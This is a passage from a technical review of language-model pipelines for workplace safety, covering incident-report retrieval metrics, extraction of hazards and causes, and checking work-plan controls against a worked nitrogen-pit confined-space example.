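The hybrid variant combines document titles, keywords written by the language model, and reranking by the cross-encoder. A second variant is the same hybrid with ten keywords. The other four use titles alone, the model's keywords alone, keywords picked by fixed rules, or embedding-based semantic search alone.

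In the next table, the precision and recall figures come from the paper. The other two columns follow from them by arithmetic.

| Variant | Precision in top five | Relevant results out of 25 | Recall in top five | Implied known relevant documents per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 0.920 | 23 | 0.243 | 18.9 |
| Title only | 0.880 | 22 | 0.234 | 18.8 |
| Rule-based keywords | 0.800 | 20 | 0.212 | 18.9 |
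| Model's keywords only | 0.760 | 19 | 0.196 | 19.4 |
| Hybrid with ten keywords | 0.720 | 18 | 0.184 | 19.6 |
| Semantic search only | 0.680 | 17 | 0.177 | 19.2 |

Each variant returned 25 results, five for each of five plans, so the hybrid and title-only searches differed by only one document. Das and colleagues take the close result as a sign that work-plan titles are informative. That is plausible for a title like "Replace leaking valve, nitrogen pit", but one like "Building 7 maintenance, phase 2" would give a title search almost no useful information.

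Semantic search alone did worst on average, but its precision varied widely across the five plans, with a spread of 0.371. If that figure is a standard deviation, the only whole-number counts that fit are five relevant reports in the top five for two of the plans, and four, three and none for the others. Semantic search would then have done respectably on the four plans where it found anything relevant, with 17 relevant results out of a possible 20.

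The same calculation gives the hybrid five out of five on four plans and three out of five on the other. With so few plans, its lead could easily shrink or grow in a larger test. Still, it is risky to rely only on a search that sometimes returns nothing useful, and keywords are an easy second way to search the collection.

### Why recall is only 0.243

The hybrid found only about a quarter of the relevant reports (a recall of 0.243), mostly because it stopped at five results.

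A precision of 0.92 means that the top five results include 4.6 relevant documents on average. If those are 24.3% of all the relevant documents known for a plan, the total is 4.6 / 0.243, or about 19. The other five variants imply nearly the same total because all six share one set of judgments. Five results can include at most five of the 19 documents, so recall can't exceed 5/19, or about 0.26.

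Dividing the hybrid's recall by this ceiling gives 0.92, the same as its precision, because recall divided by its ceiling always equals precision when there are more relevant documents than places. The recall column therefore adds almost nothing to the precision column, and the F1 scores the paper calculates from the two add nothing either.

### Documents that nobody judged

The 19 are only the relevant documents that somebody found. Nobody could read the whole collection for every plan, so Das and colleagues used pooled judgment. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) explain in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* that this method was first put into practice at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The organisers take the top results from many different searches, merge them into a pool and have people judge everything in it. They treat every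 document outside the pool as irrelevant.

If none of the six variants had ranked the coating-tank report in its top ten, nobody would have judged it, and it would have counted as irrelevant. Missing the most important document in the collection would then not have lowered any variant's score.

The hybrid's true recall therefore depends on how many relevant documents a plan really has, which nobody has measured. If there are 19, the hybrid's top five results contain 24% of them. If there are 50, they contain 9%, and if there are 200, about 2%.

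Pooling can work very well when the pool is deep and the searches are varied. For the TREC-8 collection of 1999, organisers pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs and judged between 1,046 and 2,992 documents per topic. More than twenty years later, Voorhees and colleagues added results from modern neural search models and from old runs that had not been pooled. Assessors judged 3,842 new documents and found only 158 (about 4%) relevant, and the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

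The HARNESS test used six variants from one team, with ten results from each, and the judges assessed at most 25 documents per plan. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for when such judgments are complete enough: no more than 40% of the judged items for a query should be relevant, because by then new relevant items have become hard to find. In the HARNESS test, about 19 of at most 25 judged documents were relevant, or at least 76%, so by this rule the judges stopped too early.

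The comparison is rough because TREC judged short web passages on its own scale, and Das and colleagues don't say whether a middling score of 1 counted as relevant. If it did, generous marking partly explains their 76%. But TREC had the same problem a year earlier. Voorhees, Craswell and Lin (2022) describe in *Too Many Relevants* how the 2021 judging budget ran out before assessors had found an adequate sample of the relevant documents, and conclude that many probably remained unknown.

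A shallow pool can also distort the ranking of the variants. In a large collection, documents that repeat the query's words tend to crowd relevant documents that use other words out of the top places. Most of the HARNESS variants searched by keywords or titles, so this may have made title-only search look better and semantic search look worse, since semantic search is good at finding reports that share few words with the plan.

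Users can't be expected to notice what a search has missed. In the 1980s, Blair and Maron tested a keyword system that held about 350,000 pages and found that it retrieved less than 20% of the relevant documents (*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*). The searchers believed that they had more than 75%, according to Blair's *Full Text Retrieval* (1986), because they saw only what the system had returned. That technology is long obsolete, but planners who use HARNESS also see only what it returns, so they could be overconfident for the same reason.

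The remedy is to have people judge more of the collection. Craswell and colleagues had a classifier rank the unjudged passages by likely relevance, asked assessors to judge the next 25, and repeated this until few of the newly judged passages were relevant. At two minutes per summary, one person could judge 200 reports for one work plan in less than seven hours. A quicker check is to ask experienced staff, before the search runs, which past incidents they would want a planner to see, and then look for those in the results.

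### How many results to take

In HARNESS, a language model reads the search results before the person planning the job does, so the search could return many more than the five that suit a human reader. Fifty reports of average length total about 84,000 words, which would have nearly filled GPT-4o's prompt, but the leading models of late 2026 can take several times as much. Returning ten results would raise the highest possible recall from 0.26 to about 0.53, and returning twenty would make it possible to include all 19 known documents.

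A longer list also brings in more irrelevant reports, and a model may overlook the useful one among them, as Michaels and Johnson's diagnostics suggest for scientific questions. So it makes sense to retrieve many reports, have the model screen them and show the planner only a few.

The few reports the planner reads should also differ from one another. Precision counts each result separately, so five reports of welding fires would score 1.0 for the nitrogen job even though the planner would read nothing about oxygen deficiency. This can happen in HARNESS because it merges the results of all subqueries and sorts them by one score. It could instead reserve one or two places for each subquery, so that results for "air test before entry" always appear, however many good reports there are on welding.

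A site could set the depth by the same principle, going down the ranked list for some past jobs and noting where further reports stop adding new hazards. If the coating tank turns up at rank 14 and nothing new appears after rank 30, a limit of five would miss the tank and a limit of 100 would waste effort.

### Precedents for accidents at sea

Two studies of maritime accidents address much the same search problem, but start from an incident instead of a work plan. Riley, Smithson Whitehead and Wylie (2025), in *Towards predictive accident prevention*, used incident reports from The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. Given a new incident, their system retrieves past incidents with similar embeddings. It then passes these, with the lessons learned from each, to a small language model, Gemma3-4B-IT, which writes lessons for the new incident.

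Riley and colleagues report that this search matched incidents much better than the method on the institute's own website, and that the lessons rivalled those written by a person and by ChatGPT-4.0 Turbo. Their abstract gives no recall figure. The system runs offline for use on ships, which would also suit a site that can't send its work plans to an outside service.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis*, do measure recall. They took 13,329 reports of the Korea Maritime Safety Tribunal from 1971 to 2025 and split each into three fields: a summary of the accident, its causes and the tribunal's disposition, meaning its administrative decision. They searched every field both by embedding and with BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives rare words more weight. This produced six rankings, which they combined by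 reciprocal rank fusion:

score(*c*) = the sum, over all rankings, of 1 / (60 + rank of *c*).

The formula gives higher scores to reports that place well in several rankings. With two rankings, a report that is 1st by meaning but 200th by keywords scores 1/61 + 1/260 = 0.020. A report that is 10th in both scores 2/70 = 0.029 and ranks higher, as would any report in the top 38 of both. This is sensible for ordinary incidents, but for a report like the one on the coating tank, which matches the plan's meaning but few of its words, fusion has the same weakness as a majority vote among agents.

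Kim and Kim retrieved 100 chunks for each query and divided recall by its maximum possible value, which avoids the problem with HARNESS's 0.243. Searching whole documents by embedding scored 0.18. With the three fields kept separate, keywords alone scored 0.42, embeddings alone 0.50 and the two together 0.55. Combining keywords with embeddings worked best here, as it did in the HARNESS test, and this test used far more queries than HARNESS's five work plans.

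The gain from separating the fields is harder to interpret because one case can supply up to three chunks. Forty chunks typically came from only 10 to 13 cases, whereas each result of a whole-document search is a different case. The figures 0.18 and 0.55 may therefore not measure quite the same thing, and an investigator needs distinct cases.

Kim and Kim also had no experts to judge relevance. They calculated it from each report's metadata, with a weight of 0.5 for shared keywords, 0.4 for the same type of accident, and 0.05 each for the same tribunal office and a similar year. A case counted as relevant if its total exceeded 0.5, so a case of a different accident type can be relevant only if its keywords overlap with the query's by more than 80%. An asphyxiation in a tank would almost never count as a precedent for a fire in a pit, even if the same failure to ventilate caused both. The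 measure is consistent and easy to compute, but it misses the unexpected parallels that make precedents most useful.

Retrieved cases helped the language model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, explain accidents. Another model rated its explanations 3.72 out of 5 with retrieved cases, up from 3.34 without them, though its accuracy in naming the main group of causes barely changed, from 77.1% to 77.4%. One accident was an explosion on a ship with an intoxicated crew member. The model attributed it to alcohol vapour when it had no retrieved cases, but correctly identified propane when it did.

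### Jobs with no precedent on file

Step 3 of the HARNESS search always returns the nearest match, even if it isn't close. Only the similarity cutoff of 0.5 can leave the list empty, and a moderately similar but useless report may pass it. A planner who receives five results may reasonably assume they are relevant, so the pipeline should show how close the best match was.

A job can be dangerous even if the search finds no similar accident. Such an accident may never have happened, or it may have gone unreported, since incident databases hold only what people chose or had to record. The report may also be in a collection that the system doesn't search. HARNESS's four collections come from Department of Energy institutions, so it would find the coating-tank case, which comes from the Chemical Safety Board, only if someone had added it. Nitrogen asphyxiations are also rare enough that a single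 group of sites could go a long time without one. The board counted fewer than eight a year in American workplaces.

However, rare accidents are often combinations of common events, and those events do leave records. The collection may have nothing on a death in a nitrogen pit but plenty on closed valves that leaked, gas that gathered in low places and oxygen alarms that sounded before anyone was hurt. Separate subqueries for each of these are more likely to find relevant records than one query for the whole accident. The failure-mode agent can then combine the results.

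If the search still finds no closely matching incident, the hazard report should state that plainly and list the collections searched and the queries used. A safety professional could then see, for example, that nobody had searched for "confined space", and search again with that term.

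## Extracting hazards and causes from incident reports

After a search returns the relevant reports, the pipeline extracts the same set of fields from each narrative so that it can compare the reports with a work plan. The fields are the hazard, its cause, the control that failed, the consequence and the severity. A planner can then quickly compare five similar accidents, and a site can count how often ventilation failed over ten years. Errors are easier to catch in the comparison than in the count, because a planner who doubts a field can open the report, but nobody rereads the thousands of reports behind a count.

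### One report, five fields

Suppose a site has this invented report on file:

> A technician climbed into the valve chamber to read a gauge. The technician's personal oxygen alarm sounded at 18.7%, and the technician climbed out unhurt. The chamber fan has been off for repair since Monday. The source of the gas has not been found yet.

A model might fill the fields like this.

| Field | Model's answer | Assessment |
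|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Oxygen deficiency | Correct |
| Cause | Leaking nitrogen valve | Unsupported: nobody had found the source |
| Failed control | None | Missed: the fan was off |
| Consequence | No injury | Correct |
| Severity | Near miss | Correct |

The unsupported cause is a good guess and may be true, so a reviewer could easily accept it. But if the model makes the same guess for every report of this kind, the site's count of leaking valves will rise without any evidence. The right answer was "not stated", and the prompt has to offer that option.

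The recorded severity correctly describes what happened, but not what could have happened. The same event without an alarm could have killed the technician, yet a site that sorts its reports by recorded severity would put this one near the bottom. Narratives seldom supply the missing information. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *SafeMTS Report* (2025), which covers near misses on ships, only 14% of records addressed what might have happened if nobody had caught the problem.

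One simple safeguard is to make the model quote the words that support each field and have ordinary software check that each quotation appears in the report. This would catch "leaking nitrogen valve" but not the missing fan, because an empty field has no quotation to check.

### Filled fields and correct fields

For the maritime project, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics collected 19,161 reports from eight companies, dated 2020 to 2024. Even after experts had gone through the reports by hand, only about 2% had a cause recorded in a separate field. After a language model extracted the causes, all but two reports had one.

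To test the answers, maritime experts labelled 200 reports. The best set-up used Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, and gave it labelled examples along with each report's title and short description. It named at least one of the experts' causes in 83% to 94% of reports. This measure is lenient because a report counts as a success even if the model finds only one of three causes or adds wrong ones. Readers can therefore infer little from it about missed causes.

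A stricter measure can make a model look much worse. In *Towards Harmonised Rail Safety Knowledge*, Sohi, Balan and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on about 350 railway accident reports from four European countries. The models filled 95.5% of the fields, but only 34% of the answers matched the official database. Some mismatches were only differences in wording, such as "derailment of a train" and "derailment of one or more rail vehicles". The database also had gaps, including incomplete times for 50 accidents. The real error rate is therefore unknown, but the high fill rate is not evidence that the answers are right.

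For *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two construction-safety experts marked the causes in 530 OSHA accident summaries and the words that supported them. The strongest model tested overall was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from 2026. With thirty worked examples in its prompt, it had these F1 scores when its answers had to match the experts' exactly.

| Field | F1 |
|---|---|
| Severity of injury | 97.9% |
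| Injured body part | 81.4% |
| Construction trade | 79.0% |
| Rule-breaking behaviour | 47.5% |
| Condition of the workspace | 23.2% |
| Condition of protective equipment | 13.0% |

The model did best on facts that an accident form could record with a tick box, and worst on the physical conditions that a hazard analyst most needs. Exact matching overstates this weakness, because the model often found the right passage but started or ended it in a different place from the reference answer. When an answer only had to contain the key words to count as correct, average F1 for causes and their subcategories rose from 48.0% to 76.3%.

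Only 2.4% of Qwen3.5-27B's errors were text that didn't occur in the report. About half were genuine passages that the experts had not marked as evidence for any cause. Checking that each quotation appears in the report would therefore catch few of this model's mistakes. This check would be more useful with the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, for which invented text made up between 29% and 87% of the errors, depending on how the researchers divided the questions.

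When Qwen3.5-27B processed each type of cause separately instead of all together, its keyword F1 rose from 76.3% to 80.5%, but passages filed under the wrong heading grew from 6.3% to 17.6% of its errors. Using a separate agent for each type of cause might likewise find more causes but classify them less accurately.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, which would probably score higher. But they kept only reports that explicitly described both circumstances and causes, so ordinary site reports may be harder for models to process. Their scheme has only four accident types (falls, being struck, being caught and electrocution), and the case of the technician in the valve chamber would fit none of them.

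### Sorting station reports at Ontario Power Generation

An earlier study used a model to extract only one field from each report, but local writing habits still caused problems. Any employee at Ontario Power Generation's nuclear stations can file a station condition record, which may be about an injury, a broken pump or a late delivery. Health and safety staff need to find the safety events among these records. In *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, a now-obsolete OpenAI model from 2023, for this task. Their sample had 100,000 records that people had already classified, 9,642 of them as safety events.

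The first prompt loosely described a safety event as an injury, a medical event or any unsafe condition, and GPT-4 flagged most of the records. Station staff tend to connect almost everything to safety to get work prioritized, so even purely technical reports often mention safety.

Health and safety staff then supplied three criteria, which went into the second prompt:

- Someone was injured or ill, or the situation could have directly injured someone.
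- A physical condition could directly cause injury or illness.
- The report describes a safety hazard or action to correct one.

The third prompt added that corrective action alone doesn't make a record a safety event, and that a very small chance of harm may not be enough. A later version also required a score from 0 to 100, so that the site could choose the threshold.

A confusion matrix compares a classifier's answers with the correct ones. The next table gives the matrix for each prompt. The counts are calculated from the published recall and accuracy, assuming 10,000 records with the same share of safety events as the full sample.

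| Prompt | Safety events flagged | Safety events missed | Others flagged | Others cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 956 | 8 | 7,057 | 1,979 | 29.3% |
| With three criteria | 444 | 520 | 4,370 | 4,666 | 51.1% |
| With qualifications | 861 | 103 | 2,007 | 7,029 | 78.9% |
| With score, threshold 70 | 752 | 212 | 2,078 | 6,958 | 77.1% |

The three criteria reduced false alarms by more than a third, but the larger improvement came with the qualifications. The second row is also doubtful because it relies on a stated recall of 46.1% for safety events, yet de Costa and colleagues describe this prompt as still biased towards labelling records as safety events. If 46.1% was actually the recall for the other records, the same overall accuracy would imply that GPT-4 found about 98% of the safety events, which fits their description much better.

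They call their final results the best achieved on the problem. But in the published figures, the third prompt missed about half as many safety events as the scored version did at threshold 70, and it raised slightly fewer false alarms. The samples may have differed, and lowering the scored version's threshold would catch some of the missed events but raise more false alarms.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that labelled every record as having no safety event would be right 90.4% of the time but find none of the events.

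The instruction about small chances of harm is also questionable, because a hazard can exist even when an accident is unlikely. For example, the instruction could remove a record of a slow nitrogen leak in a pit that people rarely enter. De Costa and colleagues wrote the qualifications after reading false alarms, and they don't describe the safety events that the new prompt missed. A site that tunes a prompt should read both the false alarms and the missed events with its safety staff, then test the prompt on records that nobody used for tuning.

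### Cause and effect in nuclear failure reports

Once a report is judged to concern safety, the cause of the event still has to be identified. US nuclear plants describe failures in licensee event reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Natural Language Processing-Enhanced Nuclear Industry Operating Experience Data Analysis*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, describes how analysts usually read failure reports and code details such as the system and type of component by hand. These details are used to estimate how often equipment fails. Because failures are rare, analysts would also like to use near misses and gradual wear, but to do so they need to know which events lead to which.

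Zhang, Sohag and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Event Mining With Fine-Tuned Large Language Model*, extract this information as cause-effect pairs. A pair consists of two events in the text, one of which brought about the other. The group's earlier paper, Sohag, Zhang and colleagues' *Causality Extraction from Nuclear Licensee Event Reports Using a Hybrid Framework* (2024), distinguishes three forms:

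- **Explicit:** the wording links the two events directly, as in "the breaker did not close due to a binding latch".
- **Implicit:** the reader has to infer the link, as in "The pump lost its oil. The bearing seized."
- **Embedded:** the link sits in a subordinate clause, often inside a longer chain of causes.

In the 2026 method, a trained classifier first finds passages that contain a cause. T5-CE, a language model the team fine-tuned (trained further) on annotated failure reports, then writes out the pairs. The abstract reports that the method detects implicit and embedded causes across several sentences. It lists precision, recall and F1 as the measures but gives no scores.

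The 2024 version does have scores, though its second step used 39 hand-written patterns, such as "due to" and "resulted in", instead of a language model. Two nuclear experts marked 343 pairs in 92 reports on failures of motor-driven pumps. The test set had 4,026 passages, of which 45 were causal. The classifier found about 41 of the 45 (91% recall) and raised about a dozen false alarms (77% precision). Its 99.1% accuracy means little, because calling every passage non-causal would have scored 98.9%.

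The patterns then extracted 181 of 252 pairs correctly, or 72%. Sohag and colleagues left out 27 passages whose causes were only implicit, and counting those as failures lowers the figure to 65%. If the classifier finds 91% of causal passages and the patterns correctly handle 65% of those, the two steps together correctly process about 59% of causal passages.

Embedded causes were the main source of error. One report attributed a pump trip to a poor electrical connection caused by loose screws. The printed output reversed both cause-effect pairs, listing the trip as the cause of the poor connection and the poor connection as the cause of the loose screws. Both pairs would pass a quotation check because every word comes from the report. An analyst who counted causes from this output would miss the loose screws, which appear only as an effect.

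*LERCause*, another study of these reports, describes an earlier system by Zhao and colleagues that used 184 rules and had a recall of only 74% on 330 sentences. A language model should do better with long chains, and a site could now prompt a current model instead of fine-tuning one. Training a model for the task may still be worth the effort. In the construction study, a small tagger trained on the annotated reports scored 61.6% on rule-breaking behaviour, against 47.5% for Qwen3.5-27B. A tagger also can't invent evidence, because it only marks words already in the report.

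### Eight scenarios from the steel industry

A model can also read a whole collection of reports and describe its patterns, rather than extract fields from each report. In *From Incident Narratives to Actionable Controls*, Tomasoni, Marciano and colleagues (2026) combined 4,552 iron and steel records from OSHA and from ARIA, a French accident database. They gave the combined records to ChatGPT-5.1 Thinking and asked for the most important scenarios, judged by frequency and severity. In a second prompt, they asked the same model to count the records, deaths, amputations and hospital admissions in each scenario. ChatGPT-5.1 Pro then proposed controls, drawing partly on outside sources.

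The model produced eight scenarios.

| Scenario | Share of records | Share of these that were fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Presses, shears, saws and drills | 52.4% | 17.6% |
| Heavy loads | 13.1% | 29.6% |
| Falls from height | 10.4% | 31.4% |
| Rollers, shafts and conveyors | 8.6% | 10.3% |
| Furnaces and molten metal | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Chemical and respiratory exposure | 2.8% | 25.2% |
| Electrical and other high-energy events | 2.8% | 27.8% |
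| Confined spaces and lack of oxygen | 2.4% | 51.8% |

Confined spaces stand out as rare and deadly, which agrees with the Chemical Safety Board's findings on nitrogen. But they rank lower by number of fatal records, since the percentages imply about 57 for confined spaces and about 420 for presses, shears, saws and drills.

Safety specialists and steel-industry experts reviewed whether the scenarios, counts and controls were plausible, feasible and complete, checked them against regulations and standards, and proposed changes. Their review is good evidence that the final list makes sense to people who know steelworks, and that a steelworks could put the controls into practice.

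The experts' finding that the list was plausible is much weaker evidence that the model read the records correctly. A capable model could probably name cranes, presses and molten metal as dangers in a steelworks without the records, and the experts would rightly find that list plausible too. Tomasoni and colleagues could have checked for this by asking the model for scenarios without the records, or by having the experts write their own list before they saw the model's. They did compare the model's table with independent counts from the database, but they give no figure for how well the two agreed.

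One inconsistency remained after the review. The description of electrical and other high-energy events gives their share as almost 8% of records (about 360), but the table of counts gives 2.8% (about 130). Experts asked whether a scenario is realistic have little reason to notice the mismatch. To check the counts, someone would have to draw a random sample of records and assign each one to a scenario without seeing the model's choice.

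The boundaries between scenarios also affect the results. The shares add up to 100%, so the model apparently put each record in only one scenario, but a suffocation in a tank could fit under either confined spaces or respiratory exposure. The respiratory scenario includes COVID-19 as well as solvents and dust, so a manager who saw its 25.2% fatality share might blame chemicals for deaths that a virus caused.

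### What a count of incidents measures

Even perfect extraction would reproduce the faults of the reports. The number of incidents on file depends on three things:

reported incidents = hours worked × incidents per hour × share reported.

A rise in the incident count may mean that the work became more dangerous, that people did more of it, or that they reported more of what happened. Incident databases usually don't include hours worked. Suppose a site has 200 machine incidents in a million hours of machine work and 20 confined-space incidents in 10,000 hours of entries. Machines have ten times the count, but an hour in a confined space is ten times as likely to produce an incident. The steel study's 51.8% is likewise a share of the incidents that reached the two databases. It doesn't mean that half of all entries end in death, because an entry in which nothing happened leaves no record.

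The share of incidents that gets reported is normally unknown. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) acknowledges this problem even in formal, regulator-reviewed reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants. A site that persuades its staff to report more near misses will have a worse record, even though it may be getting safer.

In the Department of Energy's ORPS database, one near-miss category also includes actual injuries too minor to meet the reporting thresholds for the injury categories, about 70 a year according to the Department of Energy (2025). A model that treats every report in that category as harmless would misclassify all of these injuries.

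The causes in an incident report are the writer's account, usually written after the outcome was known. Hindsight makes an accident look more foreseeable than it was, and it is easy to blame the last person who touched the equipment. In the construction reports, the experts found behavioural causes in 41.5% and managerial causes in only 6.4%. The people who wrote the summaries probably seldom looked into managerial causes such as poor planning, though these may be as rare as the figure suggests. A pipeline that learns from such reports would tend to recommend more training and more care by workers, which are near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls.

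Extraction can make this worse. In one of the maritime examples, somebody moving a chair on a ship's bridge bumped an unprotected switch, which closed three watertight doors. The extracted causes include poor design, but also "carelessness" for the bump. The crew's remedy was to cover the switch.

Categories also change over time. To improve the model's performance, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics reduced 23 causes to 11 and merged carelessness, laziness, distraction and fatigue into "mental lapse". The model had fewer labels to confuse, but a company can't tell from the new label whether to change its rotas or its supervision. Another revision moved many events from "inspection" to "rounds", so a chart covering both versions would show a change in shipboard activity that didn't happen. Nuclear records have a similar weakness. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control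 Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) lists inconsistent classification of failure modes among the reasons the reliability of digital controls is hard to quantify.

Replacing the model or its prompt can change the event counts, just as changing the categories does. With Ontario Power Generation's third prompt, GPT-4 would flag 2,868 of 10,000 records, although only 964 are safety events. If a new model kept the same recall but cut the false-alarm rate from 22% to 15%, it would flag about 2,216. The site's chart would then show a 23% drop in safety events, even if nothing had changed at the stations.

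When a site knows both error rates, it can correct the total. With *F* flagged records out of *N*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*, the estimated number of true events is

(*F* − *fN*) / (*r* − *f*).

For the third prompt, this gives (2,868 − 2,221) / (0.893 − 0.222), or about 964. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and it doesn't show which records are wrong.

With a language model, a site can reprocess its whole archive whenever the categories or the model change, which was seldom practical before. Old and new reports then follow the same scheme, and people need to check only a sample. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics found that an expert could review and correct all 24 fields for about three reports an hour, and it expects a model's first draft to double that rate. At six reports an hour, checking the full maritime collection would still take about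 3,200 hours, while checking a random sample of 300 reports would take 50.

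## Checking whether a work plan's controls cover its hazards

Extraction gives a pipeline two lists: the hazards that past incidents suggest and the controls that the new work plan contains. To compare them, the pipeline has to answer four questions about each hazard:

1. Does the plan name the hazard?
2. Does it pair a control with the hazard?
3. Would that control work on this job?
4. Does the control meet the site's policy?

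Text matching, which compares wording by keywords or embeddings, can usually detect whether a plan pairs a control with a hazard. It can find a hazard the plan omits only if someone supplies a list of hazards to look for. It can also check simple policy requirements. For example, ordinary software could reject a plan that sets the low-oxygen alarm at 18%, below OSHA's limit of 19.5%.

Text matching can't establish whether a control would work, because that depends on how gas, heat or electricity behaves during the job. A current language model can often reason about this, but it has to be prompted to do so. Asking "Does the plan have a control for oxygen deficiency?" encourages the model to answer yes. A better prompt is "How could someone run out of oxygen during step 4 even if everybody follows the plan?"

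### How HARNESS pairs hazards with controls

In HARNESS, the control-analysis agent checks the extracted hazard-control pairs with a component called the Hazard-Control Matcher. Das and colleagues don't explain whether the matcher compares words, compares embeddings or uses a language model, or how close two entries must be to count as a match.

A database that holds only hazard-control pairs would leave out hazards with no control, which are the ones that most need attention. The database therefore has to accept an empty control field. It also has to let one control serve several hazards. If a fan protects fitters from both fumes and oxygen deficiency, removing it from the plan leaves a gap in the controls for both hazards.

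Adding step numbers to each pair would let ordinary software catch some controls that don't work. In the nitrogen draft, the air test happens in step 2, but people are at risk in the pit from step 3 to step 6. By comparing those numbers, the software would find that the control ends before the hazard begins.

HARNESS links its recommendations to laboratory policies from the Standards-Based Management System, Oak Ridge's own collection of work requirements. The links give planners a reason to adopt the recommendations but don't test the controls already in the plan, so a substandard control could pass unless another agent recommended something better.

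The HARNESS paper reports no accuracy for extracting pairs, matching them or mapping recommendations to policy. It also doesn't compare HARNESS with the tools that Oak Ridge planners already had. The Department of Energy's *Work Planning and Control Assessment at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2019) describes an electronic planning system that gave maintenance planners a list of hazards, possible controls, and links to procedures and training. Researchers had a similar tool. Even so, the department's assessors found that the hazard analyses for two of the five chemistry experiments they reviewed didn't adequately identify, quantify or document every hazard. A language model could therefore help, but a fair test would measure how much it adds to what these tools already provide.

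### The nitrogen pit, control by control

Suppose the site with the nitrogen pit has three rules for confined spaces. Like the job, the rules are invented. Crews must monitor the air continuously while anyone is inside, close off any gas line with a blank (a solid plate across the pipe) before entry, and keep a fire watch for an hour after welding.

| Hazard | Control in the draft | Named and paired? | Would it work on this job? | Does it meet site policy? |
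|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen deficiency | One air test at the opening before entry | Yes | No, nitrogen can leak in after the test | No, the air needs continuous monitoring |
| Stored pressure | Close the upstream valve, bleed the line | Yes | Only if the valve seals | No, the line needs a blank |
| Fire | Shields, a fire watch | Yes | Probably | Unclear, the draft gives no duration for the watch |
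| Fumes | Respirators | Yes | Depends on the type of respirator | No rule |
| Electric shock | Cable inspection, dry insulating gloves | Yes | Only while the gloves stay dry | No rule |
| Falls | Barrier round the opening, ladder inspection | Yes | Partly, the barrier doesn't protect someone on the ladder | No rule |

Text matching would find a control for each of the six hazards in this draft. It would match "gas test before entry" to "oxygen deficiency" because safety documents often mention the two together. It might also count the respirators as a second control for oxygen deficiency, because both concern breathing, although a respirator that filters fumes adds no oxygen.

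A short calculation shows how quickly the air test goes out of date. Let the pit hold *V* = 10 cubic metres of air, and let nitrogen leak past the closed valve at *q* = 2 cubic metres an hour. If the gas mixes evenly, the oxygen level after *t* hours is

20.9% × *e*^(−*qt*/*V*).

The oxygen level falls below 19.5% after about 21 minutes and reaches 14% after two hours, so an accurate test at the opening could still leave the fitters unprotected half an hour later. The level would probably fall sooner close to the valve, where they are working, because the nitrogen there hasn't yet mixed with the rest of the air.

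The phrase "before entry" is also misleading because OSHA's definition of entry, in *§ 1910.146* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), includes the work that follows in the space. ISHN advises crews to retest routinely during that work and, in deep spaces, to test the air about four feet ahead of the worker and to each side. A worker using a sample probe also has to move slowly enough for the meter to respond.

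With continuous monitoring, an alarm would sound after those 21 minutes and the fitters could climb out. But the monitor doesn't keep nitrogen out of the pit, and it protects the fitters only if it works and they leave at once. OSHA counts a failure of monitoring equipment as an emergency if it could endanger people in the space. The blank would stop the gas at its source, so it ranks higher than the monitor in the hierarchy of controls. A model might recommend the monitor and omit the blank if it favours procedural safeguards, a tendency that also appears in HAZOP studies.

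Size matters as well as timing. If the planner adds "ventilate the pit with fresh air", text matching will count oxygen deficiency as covered whatever the size of the fan. With a fresh-air flow of *F*, the oxygen level settles at

20.9% × *F* / (*F* + *q*).

A fan that delivers 10 cubic metres an hour would leave the pit at 17.4% oxygen, which is still deficient, while one that delivers 100 would keep it at 20.5%. A work plan may not give the flow, so the agent should ask the planner for it and pass the figures to ordinary software.

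### False "covered" and false "missing"

The two possible errors in this kind of check are a false "covered", where the pipeline accepts a control that is absent or wouldn't work, and a false "missing", where it reports a gap although the plan already has an adequate control.

In the nitrogen job, if the pipeline wrongly marks oxygen deficiency as "covered", two fitters could die. This error is also harder for people to catch, because a safety professional with twenty plans to review will naturally spend the time on the lines the pipeline has flagged.

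When a pipeline wrongly marks a control as missing, planners usually lose a few minutes, but they may also add controls that the job doesn't need, and these can create new hazards. For example, if a blank already keeps nitrogen out of the work space, air-supplied respirators add little protection from it, and their hoses can catch on a ladder.

If *p* is the chance that a control is inadequate, flagging it makes sense when

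*p* × cost of a false "covered" > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false "missing".

If wrongly marking a hazard as covered is a thousand times as harmful as flagging an adequate control, the pipeline should flag every control with more than about a 0.1% chance of being inadequate. That would mean flagging nearly every control, and the calculation leaves out the harm done when reviewers skim a long list.

A third verdict, "can't tell", would help because the pipeline wouldn't have to guess. For the fire watch, it could report that the draft gives no duration and that the site requires an hour. The planner can fix this in a minute, and the safety professional can concentrate on the air test and the missing blank.

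### What studies of rule lookup and compliance have measured

Finding the right rule is the easiest part of the check. In *A Generative AI-Based Construction Safety Assistant Using Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hou, Walavalkar and Xiao (2026) describe an education and training assistant they built to answer questions about OSHA's construction standards, with links to the clauses behind each answer. In an automated evaluation on thirty representative questions, it scored 0.99 for factual accuracy, 0.95 for relevance of retrieved text and 0.90 for relevance of answers. These scores suggest that a pipeline can reliably quote a rule on ventilation, but a planner also needs to know whether a particular fan satisfies it.

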